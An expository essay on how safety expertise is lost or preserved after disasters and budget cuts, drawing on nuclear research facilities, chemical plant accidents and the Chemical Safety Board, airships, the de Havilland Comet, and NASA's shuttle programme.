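The committee had also praised the NRC's plans for fire research. In a later cost-cutting drive, the agency decided to end that research to save $935,000, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which objected. That sum can keep a few specialists employed, and there may be no one to replace them if they leave.

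### Saving laboratories by sharing them

Other countries were cutting research too. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, warned in 1996 that shrinking budgets could close large facilities early and break up experienced teams. It repeated the warning in 2001. Its *Collective Statement on Major Nuclear Safety Research Facilities and Programmes at Risk* said that many national programmes had ended or shrunk dramatically in the previous few years, and that industry might not have made up for the cuts in government funding. The experts who held most of the knowledge were also about to retire.

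The statement came from a committee of senior researchers and regulators, who could be expected to favour more research. But *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries*, a longer NEA study from the same year, named the facilities in danger, so readers can check what became of them. The NEA reviewed the list again in 2007 and 2021. The table shows some of the main facilities, mostly from the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Support Facilities for Existing and Advanced Reactors* (2021).

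| Facility | Country | What researchers study or studied there | Status in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | Switzerland | Cooling without pumps; gases in the containment building | Open, with shared projects |
| PKL | Germany | The cooling system of a pressurised water reactor | Open, with shared projects |
| LSTF | Japan | The cooling system of a pressurised water reactor | Open, but national support uncertain |
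| THAI | Germany | Hydrogen in the containment building | Open, with shared projects |
| CABRI | France | Fuel during a sudden surge in power | Open, with shared projects |
| RD-14M | Canada | The cooling system of a heavy-water reactor | Closed in 2019 |
| Phébus | France | Melting fuel and the radioactive material it releases | Closed |
| Halden | Norway | Fuel and materials inside a working reactor | Closed in 2018 |
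| NRU | Canada | Fuel and materials inside a working reactor | Closed in 2018 |
| JMTR | Japan | Materials inside a working reactor | Closed |

All three reviews listed PANDA as in danger of closing within a few years, but it was still open in 2021. The NEA credits its survival to shared projects, in which several countries pay for a series of experiments at one facility and all receive the results. LOFT's last experiments, before it shut in 1985, were an earlier NEA project of this kind.

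The NEA (2023) explains that interested countries split the cost of each project, but the country that owns the facility has to contribute substantially. The NEA won't take over a laboratory that its own government has stopped supporting. After the 2001 review, it organised experiments at PANDA and PKL, but not at the SPES rig, because Italy wouldn't support that facility. Each project also has to help resolve a specific safety question and lasts only a few years, so a facility's managers have to keep finding new questions and new partners.

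Some of the money also pays for training. According to the NEA (2024), students and young professionals take part in the projects, so a shared experiment can preserve a team's skills as well as its equipment.

Shared projects have worked much better for rigs that contain no nuclear fuel than for test reactors. Of the five test reactors in the table, only CABRI was still open in 2021. A test reactor needs licences, guards and fresh fuel, and is eventually expensive to dismantle. The NEA concluded that an ageing one can't survive without substantial money from its own government. Halden closed even though it had been an international project since 1958. It was in Norway, which has never had a nuclear power station. *Post-Fukushima Daiichi Co-operative Safety Research Projects and Opportunity for Future Research* (Fuketa, 2023) listed research to follow Halden among opportunities for future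 work.

Not every closure was a loss to safety research. Canada dismantled RD-14M after consulting its nuclear industry and its regulator, neither of which could name an unresolved safety question that justified keeping it. Other facilities can do part of the work of those that closed. THAI, for example, has taken over some hydrogen experiments from Canadian laboratories. A closed facility is also easier to reopen if it has not been dismantled. The United States restarted its TREAT test reactor in 2017 after leaving it idle for more than twenty years.

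Nuclear accidents explain little of this pattern. Halden and NRU were both about sixty years old when they closed, more than three decades after Chernobyl. JMTR is the most likely exception. It was already old, but Japan tightened its earthquake rules for reactors after Fukushima, and strengthening the building would have been very expensive. The new rules may therefore have helped to close a reactor used for safety research. Fukushima also led to new research. Countries set up a shared project to study what had happened inside the damaged plant, and the NEA added spent fuel pools to its list of safety problems.

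Experimental data can outlast a facility only if someone looks after them. In 2001 the NEA found that results were scattered among countries and organisations in different formats. Twenty years later, after the Halden reactor had closed, the NEA was still recommending that every shared project send it a copy of the main data.

The NEA's *Strategic Roadmap for Nuclear Reactor Safety Research* (2025) describes a growing gap between the research that countries need and the facilities they have. Many countries want to build reactors again, including types that the old facilities were never designed to test. The NEA is responding by linking facilities more permanently instead of rescuing them one at a time. Under the FIDES-II framework, countries share tests of fuel and materials in the reactors that remain. Its members met in Idaho in the autumn of 2025 (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA meeting focuses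 on irradiation experiments*, 2025). A similar framework, ATHENA, will pool money and facilities for research on cooling, according to the NEA.

The NEA's *Strengthening thermal-hydraulics research in nuclear safety* describes a shared project on reactor cooling that began in October 2025 with participants from 14 countries. One of the project's five facilities, PKL, nearly shut down in 2001.

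## Did chemical engineering lose or gain safety expertise after its disasters?

The chemical industry had three notorious accidents between 1974 and 1984, one of which killed thousands of people, but it kept growing. Farmers still needed fertiliser and manufacturers plastics, and nothing could replace the whole industry as coal could replace nuclear reactors. The industry is therefore a good test of how disasters affect safety expertise when demand continues.

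### Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

The Flixborough works in Lincolnshire, England, made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol, through six reactors in a row. In the spring of 1974 one reactor cracked. Staff removed it and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which had to bend because the openings were at different heights. The site's senior mechanical engineer had left and the company had not yet replaced him, so nobody at the works knew enough to see the danger. Nobody calculated how the pressure would push on a bent pipe with a flexible joint at each end. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the cloud of vapour exploded and killed 28 people. The official inquiry attributed the disaster to the pipe.

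On 10 July 1976, the night shift at a plant near Seveso in northern Italy stopped work for the weekend with an unfinished batch of trichlorophenol in the reactor. The batch slowly heated itself until a safety disc burst, releasing a cloud that contained dioxin, a very poisonous by-product. Nobody died at once, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease, and the authorities took over two weeks to start evacuating the worst-affected area. Runaway reactions had already released dioxin at other companies' trichlorophenol plants, including one in Derbyshire in 1968.

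At Bhopal in 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate and reacted with it, producing heat and gas. Investigators still disagree with Union Carbide about how the water got there. The plant had defences against such a reaction, but managers had switched off the refrigeration that kept the tank cool, a flare for burning escaping gas was disconnected for repairs, and the equipment for neutralising the gas could not handle so much. The plant had been losing money for years, and by most accounts it had cut the operators on each shift in the methyl isocyanate unit from twelve to six. The plant was therefore already shrinking before the disaster, and this probably contributed to it.

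### What the accidents produced

European governments responded to Flixborough and Seveso with the Seveso Directive of 1982. It required companies holding large amounts of dangerous substances to identify how a major accident could happen, explain to the authorities how they would prevent one, and prepare emergency plans. This created a need for people who could write those documents and for government officials who could judge them.

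American companies moved faster than their government after Bhopal. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and 17 companies set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which publishes guidance on process safety, the branch of chemical engineering that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. In 1990, a year after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people, Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, to write a process safety rule. OSHA issued it in 1992. The 1990 law also created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) to investigate accidents, but the board did not start work until 1998.

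### A method for finding trouble in a pipe

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) was in use before most of these laws. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company, developed it in the 1960s. A small team goes through a plant's drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. For each one, the team states what should happen, then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to imagine what could go wrong.

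Take the pipe that carries liquid from the bottom of a distillation tower to a storage tank. The team might record the following.

| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No liquid leaves | Someone left a valve shut | The tower fills to the top and overflows | A separate high-level alarm that also stops the feed |
| More | Liquid leaves too fast | A valve sticks open | The tower empties and the pump runs dry | A low-level alarm that stops the pump |
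| Reverse | Liquid flows back | The pump stops | Stored liquid enters the tower | A one-way valve |
| As well as | Water leaves with the liquid | A cooler leaks | Water collects in the tank and may boil violently if hot liquid arrives | Regular tests and draining |

Anyone can learn the words in an afternoon, but applying them well requires someone in the room who knows, for example, that a particular valve tends to stick or that operators sometimes shut it during start-up.

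OSHA's 1992 rule made this sort of study compulsory. Companies covered by the rule must analyse the hazards of each process, using a HAZOP or another suitable method, and update the analysis at least every five years. The team must include somebody with experience of that process and somebody who knows the method. If a plant has 400 pipes and vessels and a team of six spends half an hour on each, the first study takes 1,200 hours of skilled work, which the company has to pay for even when sales are poor.

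Growth, rather than the law, seems to have produced much of the expertise. ICI invented the method while it was building many new plants, with no law requiring it, and the industry opened its own safety centre seven years before the American rule. The rule extended the expertise to companies that would not otherwise have developed it and made it harder for the others to abandon it.

### A bigger profession

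Official statistics do not count process safety engineers separately from other safety engineers, so the evidence for the profession's growth is indirect. Membership of the Center for Chemical Process Safety rose from 17 companies to more than 200. A specialist journal, the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, started in 1988, and Texas A&M University opened a process safety research centre in 1995. Frank Lees's standard reference work on preventing chemical accidents grew from two volumes in 1980 to three in 1996. None of this measures skill, but it all suggests that the field grew during the years when American nuclear engineering departments were closing.

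Universities were very slow to make process safety part of the chemical engineering curriculum. A 2006 survey of American chemical engineering departments found that only about one in ten required undergraduates to study it. The following year, a runaway reaction at T2 Laboratories, a small company in Florida, killed four people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the owners, one of whom was a chemical engineer, had not recognised the danger, and it pressed for changes to the curriculum. The body that accredits American engineering degrees then began to require chemical engineering courses to cover process hazards, more than 25 years after Bhopal.

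### Why accidents come back

Trevor Kletz, who became ICI's technical safety adviser in 1968, argued for much of his later career that this knowledge did not stay where it was needed. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993), he wrote that most accidents happen because people fail to use what is already known. People learn from an accident, but after some years they move on or retire. The rule they wrote may remain, but the reason for it is often forgotten, and a newcomer who sees the rule only as an expensive habit abolishes it.

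One of his examples began in 1928, when workers at an ICI site were altering a gas pipe isolated only by a closed valve. The valve leaked and the gas exploded. The company's report recommended blocking such pipes with a solid metal plate. In the 1960s, fitters at an ICI plant opened a pump for repair with no plate in place, and the valve that should have held back the hot oil was open. The oil caught fire and killed three men, and ICI had to introduce much the same precaution again.

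Gas compressor buildings are another example. After explosions in closed buildings, engineers began leaving the sides open so that the wind would disperse leaks. Years later, designers put the walls back to reduce noise, and many did not know why earlier engineers had left the sides open.

The plants Kletz described were busy, unlike the shipyards and aircraft factories where economists looked for forgetting. But people didn't learn about past accidents, which most of them had never seen, just by keeping the plants running. Kletz chose his cases because the accidents recurred, so they don't show how many accidents people prevented by remembering earlier ones. His evidence supports the claim that companies forget, but it doesn't show that they forget more than they learn.

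### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours with the outlet valve shut, the fault in the first row of the table above. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to go off. Soon afterwards the liquid overflowed, shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or near temporary offices that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

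According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), accidents caused by overfilled towers were already well documented, but managers and operators at Texas City did not understand the hazard well. Another tower in the same unit had overfilled and released flammable vapour in 1994. The board found evidence of eight serious releases through the unit's vent system between 1994 and 2004. The refinery had investigated three of them. The vent system was a 1950s design. OSHA had called a similar one unsafe in 1992 but withdrew its complaint in a settlement. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed a safer arrangement, but management chose a cheaper option.

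Some of the lost expertise can be traced to budget decisions. In 1999 BP took over the Texas City refinery through a merger, and executives in London called for a 25% cut in fixed costs. The refinery was the largest user of BP's training department for the area, which lost half its budget between 1998 and 2004 and shrank from 28 people to eight. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching. They tested whether operators could remember facts, such as which alarm belonged to which machine, but gave them little practice in diagnosing problems. The department had asked for simulators since 2000 but had not received them. After the explosion, its head wrote that the money the accident would cost could have bought several simulators for every unit at the refinery.

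Four process safety jobs were vacant in the part of the refinery where the explosion happened. The unit had a training coordinator, but he spent only about 5% of his time training people. He spent much of the rest standing in for supervisors, scheduling staff and following up the findings of hazard and operability studies. Required safety work can apparently crowd out other safety work when the same few people have to do both.

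Managers also agreed in 1999 to eliminate, for the "short term", training that OSHA did not require. In 2003 and 2004 the budget still covered only initial training and the refresher courses that OSHA required, with nothing to improve existing operators' skills. The law protected the training it specified, but managers decided whether to fund anything more. BP was a large, profitable company in a growing world market, but that growth did not protect the additional training either.

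BP rejected this account. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reported that a BP spokesman said the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found no evidence that BP had intentionally skimped on safety to save money. But the panel was not asked to determine the cause of the explosion, and it found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. Managers can also weaken safety without meaning to. Texas City had a very low rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls and dropped tools, and BP took this as a sign that the refinery was safe from explosions too.

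The regulator also lacked expertise. The CSB found that OSHA had few inspectors trained to examine a complex chemical process and had carried out very few full process safety inspections before the accident. Most of its visits to Texas City had followed a death. After the accident, OSHA found 301 violations and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in OSHA's history. The legal duty had existed for 13 years, but it was much less effective with so few experts to enforce it.

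The CSB asked OSHA to make companies assess how mergers, reorganisations, staff reductions and budget cuts would affect safety (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, 2007). Such an assessment might have led someone at Texas City to consider who would train the operators after the number of trainers fell from 28 to 8.

BP, too, seems to have remembered the Texas City accident imperfectly. In 2022 a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, after liquid naphtha overflowed from one piece of equipment into others. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that the board's report on that fire referred back to Texas City.

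### Union Carbide after Bhopal

Union Carbide did shrink, from nearly 100,000 employees worldwide in 1984 to about 12,000 by the late 1990s, and Dow Chemical bought what was left in 2001. Bhopal was only part of the reason. The accident depressed the company's share price, which helped attract a hostile takeover bid in 1985. Union Carbide fought off the bid by borrowing heavily, then sold businesses to pay its debts. It later spun off its industrial gases business as Praxair.

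Most of those 88,000 jobs did not vanish, because buyers took over working plants along with their staff. There seems to be no public account of where the company's safety specialists went, but one plant's history gives some idea. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. In 1986 it sold its pesticide business to Rhône-Poulenc, and the Institute operation eventually passed to Bayer. Whatever the plant's engineers and operators had learned about the chemical could stay there as the owners changed.

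It was not enough to prevent a runaway reaction at Institute in August 2008. The explosion killed two workers and threw debris towards a tank of methyl isocyanate, but the tank survived. Investigators found that workers had bypassed a safety device and were restarting the unit with a new control system they had not fully learned to use. The sales two decades earlier are unlikely to have caused the accident. A firm can shrink by nearly nine-tenths without the field losing most of its people if other firms buy its plants. Nuclear reactor designers had no such buyers when American orders stopped.

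### The Chemical Safety Board

The CSB is small for a body that investigates accidents across a national industry. It had 47 staff in July 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Chemical Safety Watchdog To Proceed, With Only One Board Member* (2020), and 42 at the end of September 2025, according to CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). Its budget rose from $12 million in 2021 to $14.4 million in 2025, which roughly matched inflation. It publishes its findings and had made 1,025 recommendations by September 2025, but it can't fine anyone or write rules.

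Staff numbers are a poor guide to the board's output. By 2022 it had a backlog of unfinished investigations, some dating from 2016. It cleared them by December 2023 and issued 22 final reports in about three years, more than it had ever issued in such a short time. The board credits its current leadership. It did this work with a slightly smaller staff than before, which suggests that the earlier delays had more to do with how the agency was run than with the number of investigators. In 2025, a federal hiring freeze stopped it from filling vacancies for technical specialists and supervisors.

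President Trump has proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board in every budget he has produced. The stated aims of the 2026 proposal were to save money and "redefine the proper role of the Federal Government" (AIHA, *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year*, 2025). Congress had refused all the earlier requests, and in January 2026 it refused this one too, giving the board $14 million (Safety+Health, *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, 2026). The White House then requested no funding for the board for 2027, arguing that it is unconstitutional because the president can't direct it, and that it duplicates the work of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (Sherwood, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, 2026).

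Unlike the constitutional argument, the argument about duplication concerns expertise, and Texas City is a good counterexample to it. One of the board's main findings there was that OSHA's inspections had been inadequate, and OSHA would have had difficulty reaching that conclusion about itself. Chemical companies also want to keep the board. Their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, said it was lobbying for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Companies may like the board partly because it can't fine them, but they also learn from each other's accidents at public expense.

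On 26 May 2026, a 900,000-gallon tank of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. A House spending bill would have given the Chemical Safety Board $8 million for 2027, a cut of over 40%. Eight days after the accident, the House Appropriations Committee voted to restore the full $14 million through an amendment by Longview's congresswoman (Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026)). Congress might have restored the money anyway, as it had in other years, but the accident made it much harder to cut the board's funding.

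That money is not yet secure. A temporary law keeps most federal programmes at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Even with a full budget, the board could soon lack the members to finish an investigation. Only two of its five seats are filled, and Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more 'terrific work'* reports that both members' terms end in February 2027. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) explains that, under the board's rules, a single remaining member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. If the president appoints nobody, the investigators could find out why the Longview tank failed, but no one would have the authority to publish their report.

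## What do aircraft, airships and spaceflight show?

Unlike chemical companies, airship builders lost their customers after their disasters. Within about ten years of their worst accidents, nobody was carrying passengers by airship.

### Airships

On 5 October 1930 the R101, a British government airship on its way to India, crashed in northern France and its hydrogen caught fire. Of the 54 people aboard, 48 died, including Vincent Richmond, who had led the design, his colleague Michael Rope, and Reginald Colmore, who ran the airship programme. The crash killed some of Britain's most experienced airship engineers before the government cancelled the programme.

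Britain still had a second airship team, at a subsidiary of the engineering firm Vickers. That team had built another large airship, the R100, which flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930. But in 1931, with the Depression squeezing public spending, the government ended the programme and sold the R100 for scrap. It is hard to say whether the R101 crash or the shortage of money mattered more.

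The R100's designers moved to aeroplanes. Barnes Wallis used his experience of light metal frameworks in the Wellington bomber. Nevil Shute Norway (the novelist Nevil Shute), who had led the stress calculations, co-founded an aircraft company. They could still use their knowledge of structures, but not their knowledge of airships, such as how to stop gasbags chafing against the frame or how to moor a 700-foot ship in a gusting wind.

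The German airship Hindenburg caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937, killing 36 people. Its builder, the Zeppelin company, finished a sister ship the following year and hoped to fill it with helium, which doesn't burn. The United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and refused to sell any after Germany annexed Austria. The new ship never carried paying passengers, and the German government had it broken up in 1940. By then flying boats were regularly carrying passengers across the Atlantic, so airships would probably have lost their passengers before long even without the fire.

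Some of Zeppelin's knowledge had already left Germany in 1924, when Karl Arnstein and a dozen other engineers moved to Ohio to work for Goodyear. Goodyear went on to build more than 130 small helium airships for the US Navy during the Second World War. A successor to the Zeppelin company flew a new passenger airship in 1997. It was less than a third of the Hindenburg's length and also used helium, so its designers didn't need to know how to run a hydrogen airship safely.

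Airships are therefore the clearest case of a whole body of expertise disappearing, including the safety expertise of designers and crews. They are also the least alarming case, because the risk of dying in a large hydrogen airship ended when people stopped flying them. Losing safety expertise is dangerous when the hazard remains after the industry stops growing, as it does with nuclear reactors.

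### The Comet and the water tank

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up near the island of Elba. Airlines stopped flying Comets for about ten weeks, then started again, and in April another broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people and grounded the whole fleet.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, came to suspect metal fatigue, in which repeated loads crack a part even though each load is too small to break it. An airliner's cabin swells slightly each time the aircraft climbs into thin air and shrinks as it comes down. At cruising height, the air inside a Comet pushed outwards with a force of about 1,200 pounds on every square foot of skin.

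To find out how many flights the skin could stand, the laboratory built a steel tank 112 feet long around a Comet's fuselage, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes how engineers filled the tank and the aircraft with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. They then released the pressure and started again, simulating each flight in a few minutes. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a cabin that split would release little energy. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded and destroyed the evidence.

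The Comet's cabin split at the corner of an escape hatch window after 3,060 cycles, including its flights in service, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

This was not enough to explain the accidents. The test cabin had lasted the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours, but the Comet lost near Naples had flown for only about 2,700. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* reported that a lawyer at the public inquiry asked Percy Walker, Farnborough's head of structures, about this gap. Fatigue life varies a good deal between seemingly identical parts, but the gap was large enough that investigators needed other evidence.

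Searchers used underwater television cameras and had recovered 70% of the Elba aircraft by the end of August 1954, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The wreckage showed that the cabin had failed first, and in the same basic way as the cabin in the tank. A section of its roof, now in the Science Museum, has fatigue cracks around the hatches for its radio direction-finding equipment, although popular accounts usually blame the square passenger windows. The court of inquiry concluded that fatigue had caused the Elba accident. It gave no definite cause for the accident near Naples because nobody could salvage the wreckage, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

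Engineers had known about fatigue for more than a century but, Aerossurance explains, they lacked a good way to analyse and test a design for it. In De Havilland's own fatigue test in 1953, a section of cabin lasted about 18,000 cycles. But the company had already used that section for strength tests at much higher pressures, which stretched the metal at the most heavily loaded points and inadvertently made it more resistant to fatigue. The British rules of July 1956 therefore required a repeated loading test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

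This knowledge was unusually easy to pass on, because a competitor could read the rule and build a tank. The government sold the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry* (1955) for eight shillings. Research continued after the inquiry. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962), which was also on sale to the public, describes pressure tests on one of several Comet fuselages set aside for research.

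De Havilland lost its lead in jet airliners while most of this knowledge was being gained. Its redesigned Comet and Boeing's larger 707 both began crossing the Atlantic in October 1958, but the 707 sold far more. Farnborough should not be credited with the 707's safety, because Boeing had rolled out the prototype in May 1954, before the Comet's cabin split in Farnborough's test tank. But all later airliners had to meet a better standard of fatigue testing.

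The Comet case is almost entirely about safety expertise, mainly in research and design. That expertise survived de Havilland's setback partly because the people who solved the problem worked for the government and didn't depend on the company's sales. Airlines also still wanted jets, so other manufacturers had a reason to learn from the accidents.

### NASA before Challenger

NASA, the American space agency, shrank well before its best-known accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's budget, in 2002 dollars, as $24.7 billion in 1965, $10.1 billion in 1975 and $11.6 billion in 1985. Three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad in 1967, but the Apollo programme continued and reached the Moon two years later. The budget fell mainly because the United States had won the race to the Moon and Congress had other things to pay for.

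Between 1970 and 1974, the Johnson Space Center in Houston lost a quarter of its employees. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which later managed the space shuttle's rockets, lost half. In *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology said that a disproportionate share of the cuts over 15 years "may have" fallen on safety and quality staff at Marshall and NASA headquarters. NASA maintained that it had had enough such staff.

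The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, was more certain that the cuts had done harm, though its chapter on the subject doesn't give the number of jobs lost. It called the chapter "The Silent Safety Program" because no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when engineers argued that it was too cold to fly.

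NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's safety, reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. Marshall had its own safety and quality staff, but their director reported to the manager in charge of developing the hardware they were supposed to check.

With a few more people, NASA might have noticed that problems with the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were becoming more common. On the first nine shuttle flights, inspectors found damage or leaking gas at only one of the joints of the type that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, they found it on more than half of the flights. Nobody at NASA had put the figures together. Marshall's director of reliability said afterwards that if they had, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Listing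 25 flights and counting the faulty seals takes no rare skill, but someone has to be assigned to do it.

NASA declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and its managers seem to have assumed that routine flights needed less checking. A panel on crew safety met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA let it lapse around 1980. In 1983 the agency stopped requiring its centres to report many safety problems to the shuttle's programme managers. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights grew.

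The House committee doubted that this was the root of the problem, and blamed years of poor technical decisions more than poor communication. Managers at every level had already heard about the seals, including at a detailed briefing in August 1985, and had kept flying while they worked on a repair that would take 27 months. If the committee was right, managers might have overruled a larger safety staff too. The cuts probably made the accident more likely, but the evidence doesn't show that reversing them would have prevented it.

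NASA shrank and its oversight weakened before the Challenger accident in 1986. Anyone who compared only the agency's safety staff in 1970 and 1986 could easily blame the accident for losses that had helped to cause it.

The shuttle lost some customers because of the Challenger accident. President Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites, and the Air Force stopped relying on the shuttle. But Congress responded mainly by spending more. NASA's budget rose to $17.1 billion by 1993, in 2002 dollars, and the country spent about $12 billion recovering from the accident, including a replacement shuttle. Reactor builders had no customer willing to spend more after Three Mile Island.

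### The safety office that stayed

In July 1986 NASA set up a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the administrator. The agency also gave the safety organisations at its centres more resources. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress had created after the 1967 fire, thought the new office had "come a long way" towards independence. NASA's safety division had the lessons of the Challenger accident written up for later programmes in *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988).

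The weak point in NASA's safety oversight was its funding. GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990) found that the centres' safety organisations got over 90% of their budgets, about $124 million in all, from the offices whose projects they oversaw and from the headquarters offices above those. One safety director wrote that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity". GAO found no case in which this had weakened safety work, and NASA kept the arrangement, arguing that project managers would feel less responsible for safety if somebody else paid for it. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why safety staff should have to ask the people they check for money.

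By early 1991, less than three years after the shuttle returned to flight, some people thought NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built a bloated safety programme. It set out to cut the shuttle's costs by 3% to 5% a year. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for human spaceflight, and the International Space Station was taking money from the shuttle. The table shows the Columbia board's figures for everyone who worked on the shuttle, not just safety staff.

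| Year | NASA employees | Of whom at headquarters | Contractors' employees | Total | Shuttle budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3,781 | 120 | 26,310 | 30,091 | 4,053 |
| 1996 | 2,596 | 32 | 21,029 | 23,625 | 3,144 |
| 1999 | 1,777 | 10 | 16,291 | 18,068 | 2,998 |
| 2002 | 1,718 | 12 | 15,744 | 17,462 | 3,270 |

The total workforce fell by 42%, but the number of NASA's own employees fell by 55%. The board estimated that the budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade. That seems slightly high for the years in the table, because adjusting those budget figures for inflation as the board did for NASA's total budget gives a fall of about 32%. Part of the drop in 1994 came from Congress cancelling a new booster motor. An outside review that year found that NASA had made its early staff cuts mainly through greater efficiency.

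The later cuts reduced oversight more. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended that NASA reduce its safety and quality work "without reducing safety". The advisory panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to defend having government and contractor teams check each other's work.

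NASA followed most of Kraft's advice. In 1996 it gave a single contractor, United Space Alliance, responsibility for much of the shuttle's operation, including many safety inspections. It dropped tens of thousands of inspections that government staff had been required to do. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described "vast reductions" in NASA's own technical expertise in safety. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over managing contracts.

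The damage took a while to show. In November 1996 the advisory panel reported that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review warned that cost-cutting was eroding the shuttle programme's ability to manage risk. NASA stopped the cuts in December 1999 and began hiring again. In 2000 GAO was still worried about whether the programme could hand over leadership to a new generation.

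On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and managers had come to accept it. The investigators had expected a vigorous safety organisation but found one that had again said very little. One investigator, General John Barry, spoke of "a silent safety program with echoes of Challenger", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

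The safety office created in 1986 lasted until 2003, under a new name, but it never got direct authority over safety work at the centres or control of the money for that work. In 2001 the shuttle safety division in Houston had 22 government employees and 120 contract staff, and the shuttle programme was still paying for it. Another 1986 reform moved control of the shuttle to headquarters, but it lasted only until 1996, and the head of the programme resigned over the decision to reverse it.

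Both shuttle accidents mainly concern oversight, not manufacturing skill. Columbia was also partly a failure to use expertise that NASA still had. The board thought the engineers who assessed the foam strike during the flight were well led and had the right skills for the problem. But they had little direct contact with the managers who made the decisions, and hiring more experts would not have fixed that.

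### An engine and its drawings

The cuts of the early 1970s also broke up the teams that had built the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Each rocket used five F-1 engines, and 65 engines flew between 1967 and 1973 (*Blast from the Past* (2013)). Forty years later, a group of young engineers at Marshall took apart some of the surviving engines to find out whether an updated version could power a new rocket.

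The documents for NASA's F-1 engine are still on file, according to Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013), despite a popular story that NASA lost the plans. But the original engineers worked to a very tight deadline, repeatedly testing and changing parts, and they didn't write everything down. Workers built each engine by hand, and each had quirks that don't appear in any drawing.

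The young engineers restored the gas generator, a small burner that drives the engine's fuel pumps, using parts from museums and displays. In January 2013 the team, which included 27-year-old Nick Case, completed a series of 11 test firings, according to the Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*. Their instruments collected data that nobody had recorded in the 1960s, in a form better suited to computer models, as NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* explains.

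This work suggests that engineers can recover design know-how, since people who had never met most of the original team worked out a good deal from old hardware, documents and new measurements. It is weaker evidence about manufacturing, because they fired parts that someone else had made. They never had to build a complete F-1, and NASA chose other boosters for its next large rocket. Like the studies of Lockheed's L-1011, the case is mostly about how hard it is to make something again, and only slightly about safety.

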